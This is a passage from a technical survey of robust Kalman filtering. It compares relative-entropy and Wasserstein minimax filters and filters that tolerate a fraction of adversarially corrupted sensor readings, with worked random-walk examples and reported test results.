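The budget equation is the same as before, with $P_t$ in place of $P_t^-$. Levy and Nikoukhah inflate the predicted covariance, including the process noise, before computing the gain. Yi and Zorzi inflate the covariance after the update, then add the process noise at its nominal size. Their filter therefore gives the current reading the same weight as a Kalman filter with the same predicted covariance. Doubt about the sensor gives the next reading more weight, because the inflated covariance makes the next prediction less certain.

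The table compares the two filters in the random-walk example. The second column shows how large one noise variance could become if all the allowed relative entropy came from changing that variance alone.

| Budget $c$ | Noise variance allowed | Gain, whole model uncertain | Gain, only readings uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.0088 | 1.2 | 0.667 | 0.638 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.757 | 0.690 |
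| 0.5 | 3.15 | 0.854 | 0.775 |

Doubting the sensor increases the weight on its readings partly because, if past readings were unreliable, so is the prediction based on them. That reason is sound, but the rest of the explanation is a simplification in the game. An emission density must integrate to 1 for each state, but Yi and Zorzi require this only on average over the predicted states, so nature can also change the distribution of the state. In the random walk with $c = 0.0088$, nature raises the state's variance from 1.77 to 1.89. If it had to choose a genuine emission density, it would add noise to the reading and make it depend less on the state. The best gain for the same predicted variance would then be 0.62 instead of 0.64.

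Levy and Nikoukhah had pointed out that the problem changes when the distribution of the hidden variable is known exactly, as when an engineer knows the statistics of a transmitted signal but not of the channel. Yi and Zorzi's worst-case variance at each step is still an upper bound on the error variance under every genuine emission density in the ball, but their filter is not optimal against those densities alone.

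### Least favourable readings and stability

Yi and Zorzi's least favourable model changes the sensor noise but not the dynamics. The noise has a larger covariance than in the nominal model, and its mean is proportional to the filter's prediction error, so the reading understates how far the state is from its prediction. The model tracks the state, the previous estimation error and the previous process noise, so its state vector has three times as many components as the nominal model's. It is approximate because it drops some terms involving the process noise, which is reasonable only when that noise is small.

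For a constant budget and an observable system, Yi and Zorzi show how to compute a limit $c_{\max}$ on the budget below which the gain converges and the effect of old errors fades. The recursion converges if $\theta_t$ eventually stays below a threshold. The covariance after an update eventually exceeds a known lower bound from the Kalman filter, and for a fixed budget a larger covariance means a smaller $\theta_t$. Limiting the budget therefore limits $\theta_t$. If the budget is sufficiently small and a continuity condition holds, the mean squared error also stays bounded under the least favourable model.

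For an unstable two-component example, they report $c_{\max} = 0.5001$. Their formula gives about 0.11 with the threshold and covariance they print, but their tests on this system use budgets of 0.1 and 0.05, which are below both values. On data from the least favourable model, their filter had the smallest error variance, followed by Levy and Nikoukhah's and then the Kalman filter, with larger gaps at the larger budget. This is expected because their filter was designed for that model. The ordering also held when they slightly perturbed the dynamics.

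### Tests with faulty sensors

A more independent test used a mass on a spring with a damper, whose displacement a sensor reads every 0.1 seconds with a nominal noise variance of 0.25. Yi and Zorzi simulated 1,000 runs of 200 readings for each of four faults:

- The sensor has a constant bias of 0.1.
- The noise is uniform between −0.9 and 1.1.
- The sensor reports zero whenever its reading would be smaller than 0.1 in size.
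- One reading in ten has five times the usual noise variance.

The nominal dynamics were also slightly wrong. They used a force variance of 1 instead of 0.9 and left out a small disturbance at the damper.

Yi and Zorzi's filter used a budget of 0.5 throughout. For each run, the competing minimax filters used whichever of ten settings gave the smallest error against the true trajectory, which a real user could not know. Even so, Yi and Zorzi's filter was more accurate than Levy and Nikoukhah's under all four faults. It performed about as well as a filter that measures the distance between models by transport cost, and took about 0.02 seconds per run, compared with 4.5 seconds for the transport-cost filter. With outliers, its accuracy barely changed for budgets between 0.5 and 0.8. The errors are presented only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

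The new filter also beat a filter designed for heavy-tailed noise in the outlier test, but those outliers had only 2.2 times the usual standard deviation. Like Levy and Nikoukhah's filter, it is linear in the readings, so the clipped and weighted filters are much safer against gross errors.

Yi and Zorzi also study a version with a constant $\theta$, which removes the need to solve the budget equation. Its recursion is that of the H-infinity filter with $\theta = \gamma^{-2}$. In the spring example it did better than the Kalman filter but worse than the other minimax filters, even with the best $\theta$ for each run. Yi and Zorzi attribute this to the way a constant $\theta$ concentrates the uncertainty at the moment when the model is most vulnerable.

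Yi and Zorzi suggest a way to choose the budget without knowing the true state: run the filter with several budgets and keep the one whose predictions of the next reading have the smallest error variance. *A robust approach to sigma point Kalman filtering* (2025) extends the game with uncertain readings to nonlinear models. Like other sigma-point filters, it approximates the joint distribution of state and reading by passing a few chosen states through the nonlinear equations.

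## Worst case over models close in Wasserstein distance

Relative entropy compares the probabilities that two models give to the same values. It is infinite if the true process can produce values that the nominal model excludes, even when they lie right next to permitted ones. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far apart the values are. For distributions $P$ and $\hat P$, the type-2 version is

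$$W_2(P,\hat P) = \Bigl(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|\xi-\hat\xi\|^2\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions with marginals $P$ and $\hat P$. Each $\pi$ pairs values of the true variable $\xi$ with values of the nominal variable $\hat\xi$, and the distance is the root-mean-square gap under the best pairing. For two Gaussians it has a closed form:

$$W_2^2 = \|\mu-\hat\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Bigl[\Sigma+\hat\Sigma-2\bigl(\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr].$$

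In one dimension, the squared type-2 Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians is $(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2$. If the nominal noise has mean 0 and variance 1, a radius of 0.5 allows a bias of up to 0.5 or a standard deviation of up to 1.5 (a variance of 2.25).

### Which models the ball contains

Suppose a sensor rounds its readings to the nearest 0.1. The distribution of the rounded readings has infinite relative entropy to any Gaussian model, but rounding moves it by only about 0.03 in Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance also works when the nominal model contains exact relations, a case in which Levy and Nikoukhah had to add noise to every component. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs such a relation, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1.

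For Gaussian noise with variance 1, every model within relative entropy $c$ is also within Wasserstein distance $\sqrt{2c}$, by Talagrand's inequality. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.133 therefore contains every model allowed by the relative-entropy budget of 0.0088. It also contains the models with rounding.

Gross errors add a lot to the distance under both measures. If a fraction $p$ of readings is wrong by 100, the distance is about $100\sqrt p$, so a radius of 0.5 allows one such reading in 40,000. Covering a tenth of the readings would take a radius of about 32, so a small ball gives no protection against arbitrary replacement.

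### Why the worst case is Gaussian

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering*, put the ball around the joint distribution of the state and the reading. An adversary picks any distribution in the ball, and the designer picks any function of the reading as the estimate. Three facts reduce this infinite-dimensional search to a choice of covariance matrix. Ding, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, use the same facts for a related problem.

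If the state and reading are jointly Gaussian, the best estimator is linear. The mean squared error of a linear estimator depends only on means and covariances. If a distribution lies within a given distance of a Gaussian, then the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as that distribution lies at least as close. Allowing non-Gaussian distributions therefore does not increase the worst-case error of a linear estimator.

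The order of play does not matter. A mixture of two joint distributions in the ball is also in the ball, so nature's set is convex. The expected squared error is linear in the distribution and convex in the estimator, so a minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum and maximum. The result is a saddle point, where neither player gains by deviating.

To find it, the filter solves

$$\max_{\Sigma}\ \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_{xx}-\Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{yy}^{-1}\Sigma_{yx}\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Tr}\Bigl[\Sigma+\hat\Sigma-2\bigl(\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr]\le\rho^2,$$

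where $\rho$ is the radius and the subscripts mark the blocks of $\Sigma$ for the state and the reading. The objective is the error variance of the best estimator for covariance $\Sigma$, and the gain is $\Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{yy}^{-1}$. Extra matrix variables replace the inverse and the square root, which turns the problem into a semidefinite programme: a linear objective under constraints that certain matrices have no negative eigenvalues. The resulting error covariance then goes into the next prediction step.

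### The weight on the reading depends on what the ball covers

Suppose the state has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor reads it once with noise of variance 1. The ordinary estimate gives the reading a weight of 0.5. The table shows the robust weight when a ball of radius 0.5 surrounds different parts of the model.

| What the ball surrounds | Least favourable model | Weight on the reading | Worst-case squared error |
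|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nominal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensor noise | noise variance 2.25 | 0.308 | 0.69 |
| State | state variance 2.25 | 0.692 | 0.69 |
| State and noise, one ball each | both variances 2.25 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| State and noise, one joint ball | both variances 1.63, correlation −0.38 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| State and reading, one joint ball | state variance 1.94, reading variance 1.96 | 0.43 | 1.58 |

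Doubt about the sensor lowers the weight on the observation, and doubt about the state raises it. Doubting the wrong one can give a larger error than keeping the ordinary weight. If the state's variance is really 2.25 but the designer has put the ball around the noise, the squared error is 1.17, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary weight of 0.5.

When the ball is around a joint distribution, the variables can also be correlated in the worst case. For state and noise, this correlation is negative, so the noise cancels part of the state's deviation from its mean in the observation.

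### When no saddle point exists

Engineers usually assume that the state and the sensor noise are independent, and place a separate ball around the distribution of each. The possible joint distributions then do not form a convex set, because a mixture of two independent pairs is generally not an independent pair. Earlier work showed how to solve this problem with a semidefinite programme when a saddle point exists, but Ding and colleagues proved that a saddle point does not always exist.

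Their counterexample uses the same model with both radii equal to 2. The largest standard deviation in each ball is 3, and if both variances are 9, the best weight is 0.5 and the mean squared error is 4.5. With that weight fixed, the error rises to 5 if both standard deviations are 2 and the means are $\sqrt3$ for the state and $-\sqrt3$ for the noise, which the balls also allow. The error is larger because fixed biases of opposite sign always add in the estimation error, while independent random deviations partly cancel.

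The usual programme therefore gives 4.5, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. In the example, symmetry makes 0.5 the best weight for a linear estimator, so the best guarantee for linear estimators is 5. Ding and colleagues give a second semidefinite programme that finds the best linear estimator and its guarantee in the general case. Whether a nonlinear estimator could do better than 5 in the example is an open question.

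A saddle point always exists if

$$\rho_x\rho_w \le \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma_x)\,\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma_w)},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_w$ are the radii and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. For a scalar state and reading the condition is exact. It always holds if one radius is zero, so a designer who doubts only the sensor never meets the problem. Fixing the means at their nominal values also removes it, since the remaining choice of covariances is a convex problem.

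### Filters that use a separate ball at each step

The simplest robust filter places Wasserstein balls around the distributions of the process noise and the measurement noise at every step. For the random walk, the worst case always has the largest variances the balls allow. The robust filter is therefore the Kalman filter for a model with variances $(1+\theta_w)^2$ and $(1+\theta_v)^2$, where $\theta_w$ and $\theta_v$ are the radii of the two balls. The table gives the steady-state mean squared error under three possible true models.

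| Filter | Gain | Nominal model true | Reading variance 2.25 | Step variance 2.25 | Shift from a reading wrong by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 0.618 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 61.8 |
| Radius 0.5 on reading noise | 0.481 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 48.1 |
| Radius 0.5 on step noise | 0.750 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 0.75 | 75.0 |

Placing the Wasserstein ball correctly reduces the error by 8% to 10%, but misplacing it raises the error by 20% to 38%. All three filters are linear, so a gross error in an observation can still shift their estimates by any amount.

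If a single ball of radius 0.5 surrounds both noise terms together, the gain stays at 0.618, so the estimates are identical to the Kalman filter's. The filter's reported variance rises from 0.618 to 1.39, which matters only if the reported uncertainty is used, for example by a robot deciding how far to stay from a wall.

When the noise has several components, nature's choice depends on the gain. For a gain $K$, the least favourable measurement noise has covariance

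$$\Sigma_v = \gamma^2(\gamma I-K^\top K)^{-1}\,\hat\Sigma_v\,(\gamma I-K^\top K)^{-1},$$

where the radius determines $\gamma$. The inflation is greatest in the directions that the gain passes on most strongly to the estimate. A designer who simply multiplies the whole covariance by a constant misses this.

### Steady states and computing cost

In a linear model with fixed radii, the programme does not depend on the readings, so an engineer can solve it in advance, as with the ordinary Kalman gains. If the covariances converge, the filter can use one constant gain for the rest of the run and needs no more computation than a Kalman filter. Jang, Hakobyan and Yang (2025) study this constant-gain version in *On the steady-state distributionally robust Kalman filter*.

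Whether the error covariance stays bounded depends on which distribution the ball surrounds. With separate balls around the noise terms, the noise's standard deviation in any direction can exceed its nominal value by at most the radius. The filter is then a Kalman filter whose noise covariances vary between fixed limits, so by standard theory its error covariance stays bounded at any radius, provided that the system is observable and the nominal noise reaches every component of the state. Zorzi's convergence proof for relative-entropy filters requires a small tolerance, because those filters inflate the covariance carried over from the previous step as well as the noise. For the random walk, the filter also settles to a constant gain at every radius, which is a stronger property than staying bounded.

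### One ball around the whole sequence

Using a separate ball for the noise at each step assumes that the noise is independent over time. *Distributionally robust Kalman filtering over finite and infinite horizon* (Kargin, Hajar and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one ball around the distribution of the entire noise sequence. The worst-case noise can then be correlated over time and deviate more from the nominal model at some steps than at others.

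Let a linear filter turn the stacked noise $\xi$ into the stacked errors $L\xi$. The root of the expected total squared error, over all distributions within $\rho$ of the nominal one, is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|L\hat\xi\|^2}+\rho\,\|L\|,$$

where $\|L\|$ is the largest factor by which the filter amplifies any noise sequence. The Kalman filter minimises the first term, and the H-infinity filter minimises the second. A small radius thus leads to a filter close to the Kalman filter, and a very large one to a filter close to the H-infinity filter.

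In the random walk, suppose the whole-sequence ball allows the same average squared deviation per step as a ball of radius 0.5 around both noise terms at each step. At a gain of 0.618, the worst average squared error is 1.60, compared with 1.39 for the step-by-step balls. The extra error comes from slow drift, which independent noise cannot produce. Raising the gain to about 0.69, the best constant value, lowers the worst case only to 1.57, so changing the gain recovers little of the difference in this example.

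Whole-sequence designs take a lot of computation because a general linear estimator of this kind has a separate gain matrix for every pair of times. For 100 steps, that means choosing 5,050 matrices together. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust State Estimation via System Level Synthesis* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that handles the infinite horizon with a rational approximation, a filter that carries a fixed number of variables from step to step.

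Feng and colleagues also design over a whole sequence, but they object to the Wasserstein ball. Its worst-case distribution can be discrete, with all the probability on isolated points, whereas real noise usually varies continuously. Guarding against such distributions makes the estimator too pessimistic. This objection is strongest when the centre of the ball is a set of recorded noise samples. It is weaker with a Gaussian centre and squared error, because a Gaussian worst case then exists, as shown above.

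Their remedy is the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the cost of moving probability in order to penalise discrete distributions. Without that term, it reduces to the Wasserstein distance. They prove a probabilistic guarantee for the resulting set when only finitely many samples are available, and turn the design into a finite convex programme. In their simulations the estimator was more accurate than existing designs, particularly with few samples.

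### Linearisation error as extra noise

The extended Kalman filter ignores the curvature of the state and sensor equations. *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the ignored part as additional noise and enlarges the Wasserstein ball to cover it.

If the slope of the state equation changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of state, then linearising around an estimate with error $e$ leaves a remainder no larger than $\tfrac12L_f\|e\|^2$. The same holds for the sensor equation with a constant $L_h$. Adding a remainder to the noise moves its distribution by at most the remainder's root-mean-square size. By the triangle inequality, a ball around the nominal noise contains the true noise plus remainders if its radius is

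$$\theta + \sqrt{\eta_f^2+\eta_h^2},$$

where $\theta$ covers errors in the noise model and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_h$ bound the two remainders.

The radius depends on the remainders, which depend on the estimation error, which in turn depends on the radius. Jang and colleagues avoid this circularity by carrying an upper bound on the error from step to step. The bound from the previous step gives the remainder in the state equation, this gives a bound on the prediction error, and that gives the remainder in the sensor equation. At each step the filter then solves a semidefinite programme with the new radius. Their theorem guarantees that the true mean squared error of the nonlinear filter stays below the bound if the filter stays in the region where $L_f$ and $L_h$ hold, the gain and the slopes have known limits, and the errors do not have very heavy tails.

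The bound is loose because it adds root-mean-square errors as though the errors were perfectly correlated. For the random walk, which is linear, it gives a squared error of 2.62 instead of 0.618. With noise of that size and a curvature constant $L_f$ above 0.29, the bound would grow without limit. The paper's experiments use constants of 0.3 to 0.5 for the state equation, but with much less noise. For practical use, Jang and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case limits with values measured during the run, which gives a tighter figure that the theorem does not cover.

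In the navigation test, a robot drives to a goal past an obstacle, using three radio beacons and a heading sensor. Its controller keeps a safety margin proportional to the filter's estimated uncertainty. The nominal noise covariances were between an eighth and a quarter of the true ones. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision, including runs from a harder test with recorded pedestrian movements.

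| Filter | One obstacle, 100 runs | Crowd, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman, nominal noise | 77% | 100% |
| Extended Kalman, true noise | 43% | 100% |
| Robust | 1% | 66% |

The second row is the most informative, because the ordinary filter's margin was too small even with the correct noise covariances. However, the comparison doesn't include an ordinary filter with a wider margin, so it is unclear whether the robust filter did better because it estimated position more accurately or because it was more cautious. In a radar-tracking test, where the nominal covariances were a tenth of the true ones, the robust filter also had a lower average error, and its advantage grew as the target turned faster. Each update finished within the 0.2-second sampling interval.

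### Robot localisation

A filter cannot correct a biased sensor if its Wasserstein ball contains only distributions with the nominal mean. *WRAP* (Jang, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore first estimates the current mean and covariance of the noise with an adaptive module, such as a neural network trained on past runs. A Wasserstein step then keeps that mean, finds the least favourable covariances within separate balls for process and sensor noise, and computes the gain.

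They tested this on 18 flights of a small drone that located itself by ultra-wideband radio and inertial sensors, while moving obstacles sometimes blocked the radio signals. The fixed nominal filter had an average position error of 0.230 metres. The Wasserstein step alone reduced it by 3.9%, the adaptive module alone by 19.8%, and the two together by 27.4%. When the Wasserstein step could only scale each covariance by a constant, the combined reduction was 19.5%, so the step's benefit came from inflating the noise in particular directions.

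One of the four arrangements of radio anchors was an exception to the average result. There, the adaptive module raised the error from 0.211 to 0.224 metres, while the Wasserstein step alone lowered it to 0.178. The readings in that arrangement had little bias but more large errors than the nominal covariance implied.

In six outdoor runs with satellite positioning, by contrast, most of the error was bias. The adaptive module reduced the error by 16.1% alone and by 15.7% with the Wasserstein step added. These figures overstate the module's benefit because its training data included the same six runs. The Wasserstein step helped more with the reported uncertainty. A standard consistency score, which should average 3, was 22.7 for the nominal filter and 4.0 with the Wasserstein step alone. The step also helped two classical adaptive methods that had come to give the satellite readings far too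 much weight. Used alone, these methods raised the position error by 38.6% and 24.0%, but with the Wasserstein step they reduced it by 3.0% and 7.1%.

On a small onboard computer, WRAP's robust step took 0.05 milliseconds per radio reading and 2.92 milliseconds per satellite reading. The robust step uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which solves a series of simpler linear problems, and it starts from the previous step's answer. WRAP rejects gross outliers with the original filter's threshold and does not make that threshold robust.

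### Choosing the radius

When the nominal covariance is estimated from data, the radius can be based on the sampling error. Ding and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 samples, measured the distance between the sample covariance and the true one, and set the radius to the 95th percentile of these distances. For one noise term with variance 1, this gives a radius of about 0.14, enough to cover a true variance of 1.30. In 3,000 simulated problems with 10 or 20 dimensions, their robust linear estimator had a smaller excess error than the estimator that trusted the sample covariances, and the advantage grew with dimension. They drew the samples from the true distribution, which is unknown in practice, so a user would have to resample the data instead. The radius also accounts only for sampling error, so if a sensor changes after calibration, its noise distribution can fall outside the ball.

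The other approach is to try several radii and keep the best. For the extended filter, Jang, Lee and colleagues chose the radius with the smallest error in simulations where the true state was known. The WRAP tests used the best of eight values between 0 and 5, judged on other runs with reference positions. On real data, this approach needs a period when a more accurate instrument measures the true state.

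A radius also has units. If position is in metres, changing to centimetres multiplies the distance between two position-noise distributions by 100, so the same numerical radius describes a much smaller ball. When one ball combines positions in metres with angles in radians, the choice of units also determines how the worst case divides the allowed perturbation between position and angle. The WRAP tests therefore used radii tuned separately for each filter.

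In the random walk example, a ball of the wrong size increases the error. The ball is drawn around the distribution of the reading noise, and the last two columns give the average squared error for two true noise variances.

| Radius | Gain | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.542 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.83 | 1.14 |
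| 2 | 0.282 | 1.23 | 1.43 |

A Wasserstein radius of 0.5 exactly covers a variance of 2.25. A radius of 0.25 gives most of the benefit and loses only a third as much accuracy on clean data. A radius of 1 still beats the Kalman filter when the noise is high, but a radius of 2 is worse than no robustness, even for the fault it was meant to cover.

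## When a constant fraction of readings is arbitrary

A small Wasserstein ball does not protect against frequent gross errors, and the theorems for clipped and weighted filters cover only one reading or one update at a time. If one reading in ten is false, a long sequence contains thousands of false readings, and an adversary can make them consistent with each other. A guarantee for this case must bound the error of the whole estimated path.

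### Rare outliers from a known distribution

Schick and Mitter, in *Robust Recursive Estimation in the Presence of Heavy-Tailed Observation Noise* (1994), proved an early guarantee for repeated outliers. Their model is Huber's contamination at rate $\varepsilon$, except that the filter's designer knows $\varepsilon$ and the outlier distribution. As in Nahi's problem, the exact estimate after $t$ readings is an average over $2^t$ patterns of good and bad readings.

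The method keeps only the patterns with at most one outlier in a recent window. One Kalman filter uses every reading, and each of the others skips one recent reading. A smoother estimates the state at the skipped time from the remaining readings. The method uses this estimate to compute the probability that the skipped reading was an outlier. The final estimate averages the filters' estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

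The window can be short because old errors in a Kalman filter shrink at each step. If each step multiplies them by $\kappa$, the window length $\omega$ is the smallest whole number with $\kappa^\omega \le \varepsilon$. In the random walk, $\kappa$ is 0.382, so the window is five readings at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and three at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The omitted patterns cause an error of order $\omega^2\varepsilon^2$ with an unspecified constant, so the guarantee is informative only as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. About one window in 1,000 holds two or more outliers at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and 2.8% do at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In such a window, every filter in the bank uses at least one false reading, and Schick and Mitter warn that the estimate may then be badly wrong. A larger bank that allowed for pairs of outliers would still fail when a window held three.

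Schick and Mitter tested the filter on states that decay quickly, in 200 simulated runs of 50 steps. On clean data, its squared error was 1.5% above the Kalman filter's when designed for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and 10% above when designed for 0.1. At the moment of an outlier from a Cauchy distribution, its error was about 1% of the Kalman filter's. A single filter built on Masreliez's score function did almost exactly as well, and Schick and Mitter say that whether the extra filters are worth having depends on the application.

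### An adversary who cannot choose the times

Chen and colleagues drop the assumptions that the outlier distribution is known and that outliers are rare. In their model, nature first generates the whole trajectory and all the true readings. Then a coin toss at each time gives an adversary control of the reading with probability $\eta < 1/2$. The adversary knows the entire trajectory, including later states, has unlimited computing power, and can replace the readings it controls with any values.

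Chen and colleagues compare their algorithm with an oracle, in this case a Kalman smoother that skips the false readings, rather than with the true states. More samples can bring an estimate of a fixed mean as close to the truth as desired, but a filter gets only one reading for each new state. Even with clean readings, the smoothed estimate of a random walk has a squared error of 0.447.

Let $a_t$ be 1 if reading $t$ is clean and 0 if it is corrupted. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each component of the process noise, $\tau^2$ that of the measurement noise, and $r_0^2$ that of the starting state. The loss of an estimated path $\hat x$ is

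$$L(\hat x) = \frac1T\Bigl[\sum_t a_t\,\frac{\|y_t - H\hat x_t\|^2}{\tau^2} + \sum_t \frac{\|\hat x_t - F\hat x_{t-1}\|^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\|\hat x_0\|^2}{r_0^2}\Bigr].$$

This is the smoothing objective with the corrupted readings left out. The oracle's path minimises it, and its minimum is OPT. The excess risk of a path $\hat x$ is $L(\hat x) - \mathrm{OPT}$, which is a squared distance from the oracle's path because $L$ is quadratic. In the random walk with a tenth of the readings corrupted, an estimate that differs from the oracle's by 1 at every time has an excess risk of 0.9.

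### The offline guarantee

For any $\eta \le 0.49$ and any system that meets two conditions on its dynamics, a polynomial-time algorithm returns a path that, with high probability, satisfies

$$L(\hat x) - \mathrm{OPT} \;\le\; C\,\eta\log\tfrac1\eta\,\Bigl(n_y + n_x\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\log\log T\Bigr) + o(1).$$

Here $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the dimensions of the state and of each reading. The factor $C$ depends on the system, the logarithm of $n_x$ and the allowed failure probability, but not on $T$. The $o(1)$ term goes to zero as the sequence gets longer.

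The double logarithm grows very slowly, from 2.6 for a million readings to 3.3 for a trillion. When no readings are corrupted ($\eta = 0$), the algorithm returns exactly the Kalman smoother's path with high probability. The value 0.49 can be replaced by any fixed number below one half, but no algorithm can tolerate a corrupted fraction of one half or more.

The first condition, uniform stability, requires a constant $\rho$ such that $\|F^j\| \le \rho$ for every $j$. The random walk satisfies this with $\rho = 1$. The theorem does not cover the constant-velocity model, which is standard in tracking, because an error in the velocity makes the position error grow without bound.

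Chen and colleagues exclude unstable systems on the grounds that even the oracle diverges if too many readings are missing. This does not justify excluding mildly unstable systems, because the optimal filter can tolerate many missing readings when the state grows slowly.

The second condition, complete observability, requires a window length $s$ for which the observability Gramian has no eigenvalue close to zero. Corruption can hide part of a state even when this holds. Suppose a state has ten components that rotate past a sensor, which reads one at a time. Ten clean readings reveal the whole state, but if a tenth of readings are corrupted at random, ten in a row are clean only 35% of the time. A longer window will eventually include a clean reading of every component. But an adversary who could choose which readings to corrupt could keep one component hidden by corrupting every reading of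 it, which is exactly a tenth of the readings.

### When a simple threshold is enough

If the dynamics contract, so that $\|F^j\|$ shrinks exponentially in $j$, a much simpler method works. Chen and colleagues take the steady-state Kalman filter, use only the last $h$ readings, and output zero whenever the result exceeds a threshold $b$. The chance that any of the $h$ readings is corrupted is at most $\eta h$. If none is, the result is close to the Kalman estimate. If any is, the error is at most about $b$, because the state stays near zero. With $h$ proportional to $\log(1/\eta)$ and a suitable $b$, the expected squared distance from the estimate the Kalman filter would give on the true readings is of order $\eta^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

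The method degrades as the contraction weakens, because the threshold has to be larger than the typical size of the state. If a scalar state keeps 90% of its value at each step and noise of variance 1 is added, its standard deviation is 2.3. The standard deviation rises to 7.1 if the state keeps 99%, and to 22 if it keeps 99.9%.

In the random walk, no fixed threshold on the size of a reading works. After 10,000 steps the state is typically about 100 from its start, so any threshold must either let through false readings of size 100 or discard many good ones. If one reading in a hundred is wrong by 100, the Kalman filter's average squared error rises by about 45. Filters that clip the innovation avoid the threshold problem because they compare each reading with the current prediction, but Chen and colleagues note that these filters lack strong guarantees when a constant fraction of readings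 is corrupted.

### How the algorithm works

If the designer knew the labels $a_t$, a Kalman smoother would finish the job. The algorithm treats the labels as unknown. It looks for a path $\hat x_t$ and labels $\hat a_t \in \{0,1\}$ that minimise the loss computed with $\hat a_t$, subject to conditions that the true path and the true labels satisfy with high probability:

- At most a fraction $1.01\,\eta$ of the labels are 0.
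- The path implies no noise term larger than Gaussian noise would produce somewhere in $T$ steps.
- In every window of $\ell$ steps, the readings with label 0 account for at most a share $\eta$ of the window's observability Gramian, plus a sampling error that grows like $\sqrt\ell$.

The last condition uses the randomness of the times. For the random walk, it limits the number of readings with label 0 in any window to $\eta\ell$ plus a multiple of $\sqrt\ell$.

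Suppose $\eta = 0.1$. In a long window, about a tenth of the readings are false and about a tenth have the label 0, so at least about 80% are clean and have the label 1. At those times the estimated path and the true path both pass close to the same reading, so they are close to each other. This lower bound falls to about 2% at $\eta = 0.49$ and to zero at $\eta = 0.5$.

When the state has several components, the corrupted readings may be the ones that carried most of the information about some direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting error does not persist. In an observable system, a component that barely affects the readings over a long window must have shrunk almost to nothing by the end of it, and the clean readings determine the other directions. The squared error at the start of each window is therefore at most half of what it was at the start of the previous window,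 plus a noise term.

The comparison with OPT requires the oracle's path to satisfy the conditions too, so that the minimum is no worse than the oracle's loss. Given the clean readings, the true path is a draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on the oracle's path. Once the labels are fixed, the conditions on the path define a convex set, and the draw lands in that set with high probability. If the centre lay outside the set, a hyperplane would separate the two, and the draw would miss the set with probability at least one half. The oracle's path must therefore lie in the set.

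Searching over all $2^T$ patterns of labels takes exponential time, so Chen and colleagues use a sum-of-squares relaxation instead. This is a semidefinite programme whose unknowns stand for averages of products of up to four variables, such as $\hat a_t\hat x_t^2$, over an imaginary distribution of solutions. The programme makes these averages consistent with the conditions and requires every square to have a non-negative average, but there may be no real distribution with those averages. An inequality still holds for them if it can be proved using only sums of squares of low degree. Chen and colleagues prove each step of their argument this way, so the guarantee holds for the averaged path that the algorithm returns.

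This first programme needs windows about as long as $\log T$, because the condition on labels must hold in every window at once. It yields a confidence band around the estimate, with width of order $(\log T)^{1.5}$, that contains the true state at every time after a short initial period, with high probability. Any band that holds at every time must widen somewhat as $T$ grows. For example, in a million readings with a tenth corrupted at random, about seven stretches of 20 readings have at least ten corrupted, and in those stretches the adversary can make a false path look as convincing as the true one.

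Such stretches are too rare to matter much on average, so a second programme can use windows only about as long as $\log\log T$. An extra label marks the windows where the condition on the Gramian fails, which is about one in $(\log T)^3$. In those windows the band limits the squared error to about $(\log T)^3$, so together they add only a constant to the average loss.

### Filtering as the readings arrive

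The algorithm so far is a smoother. To turn it into a filter, Chen and colleagues run the first programme again at each time, on all the readings received up to then, and work out from its path what each past reading should have been. If a received reading differs from that value by more than $r$, the width of the band, they replace it with the value. An ordinary Kalman filter then runs over the cleaned sequence. Any false reading left in the sequence is within $2r$ of the true one, and its effect on the filter's estimate decays at the usual rate, an idea they take from Schick and Mitter.

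Their summary of the result compares the squared errors in predicting the next state. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1T\sum_t\|\hat x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}\|^2 - \frac1T\sum_t\|\hat x^{o}_{t+1} - x_{t+1}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-\kappa}\left(\eta + O\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac{\eta\log(2/\delta)}{T}} + \tfrac{\log(2/\delta)}{T}\Bigr)\right),$$

$$r = C\eta\Bigl(n_y + n_x\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\log T\Bigr) + o(1).$$

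Here $\hat x_{t+1}$ is the algorithm's prediction from the readings up to time $t$, $\hat x^{o}_{t+1}$ is the oracle Kalman filter's, and $\kappa$ is again the factor by which the filter's old errors shrink. The single logarithm replaces the double one because the filter uses the band rather than the refined path.

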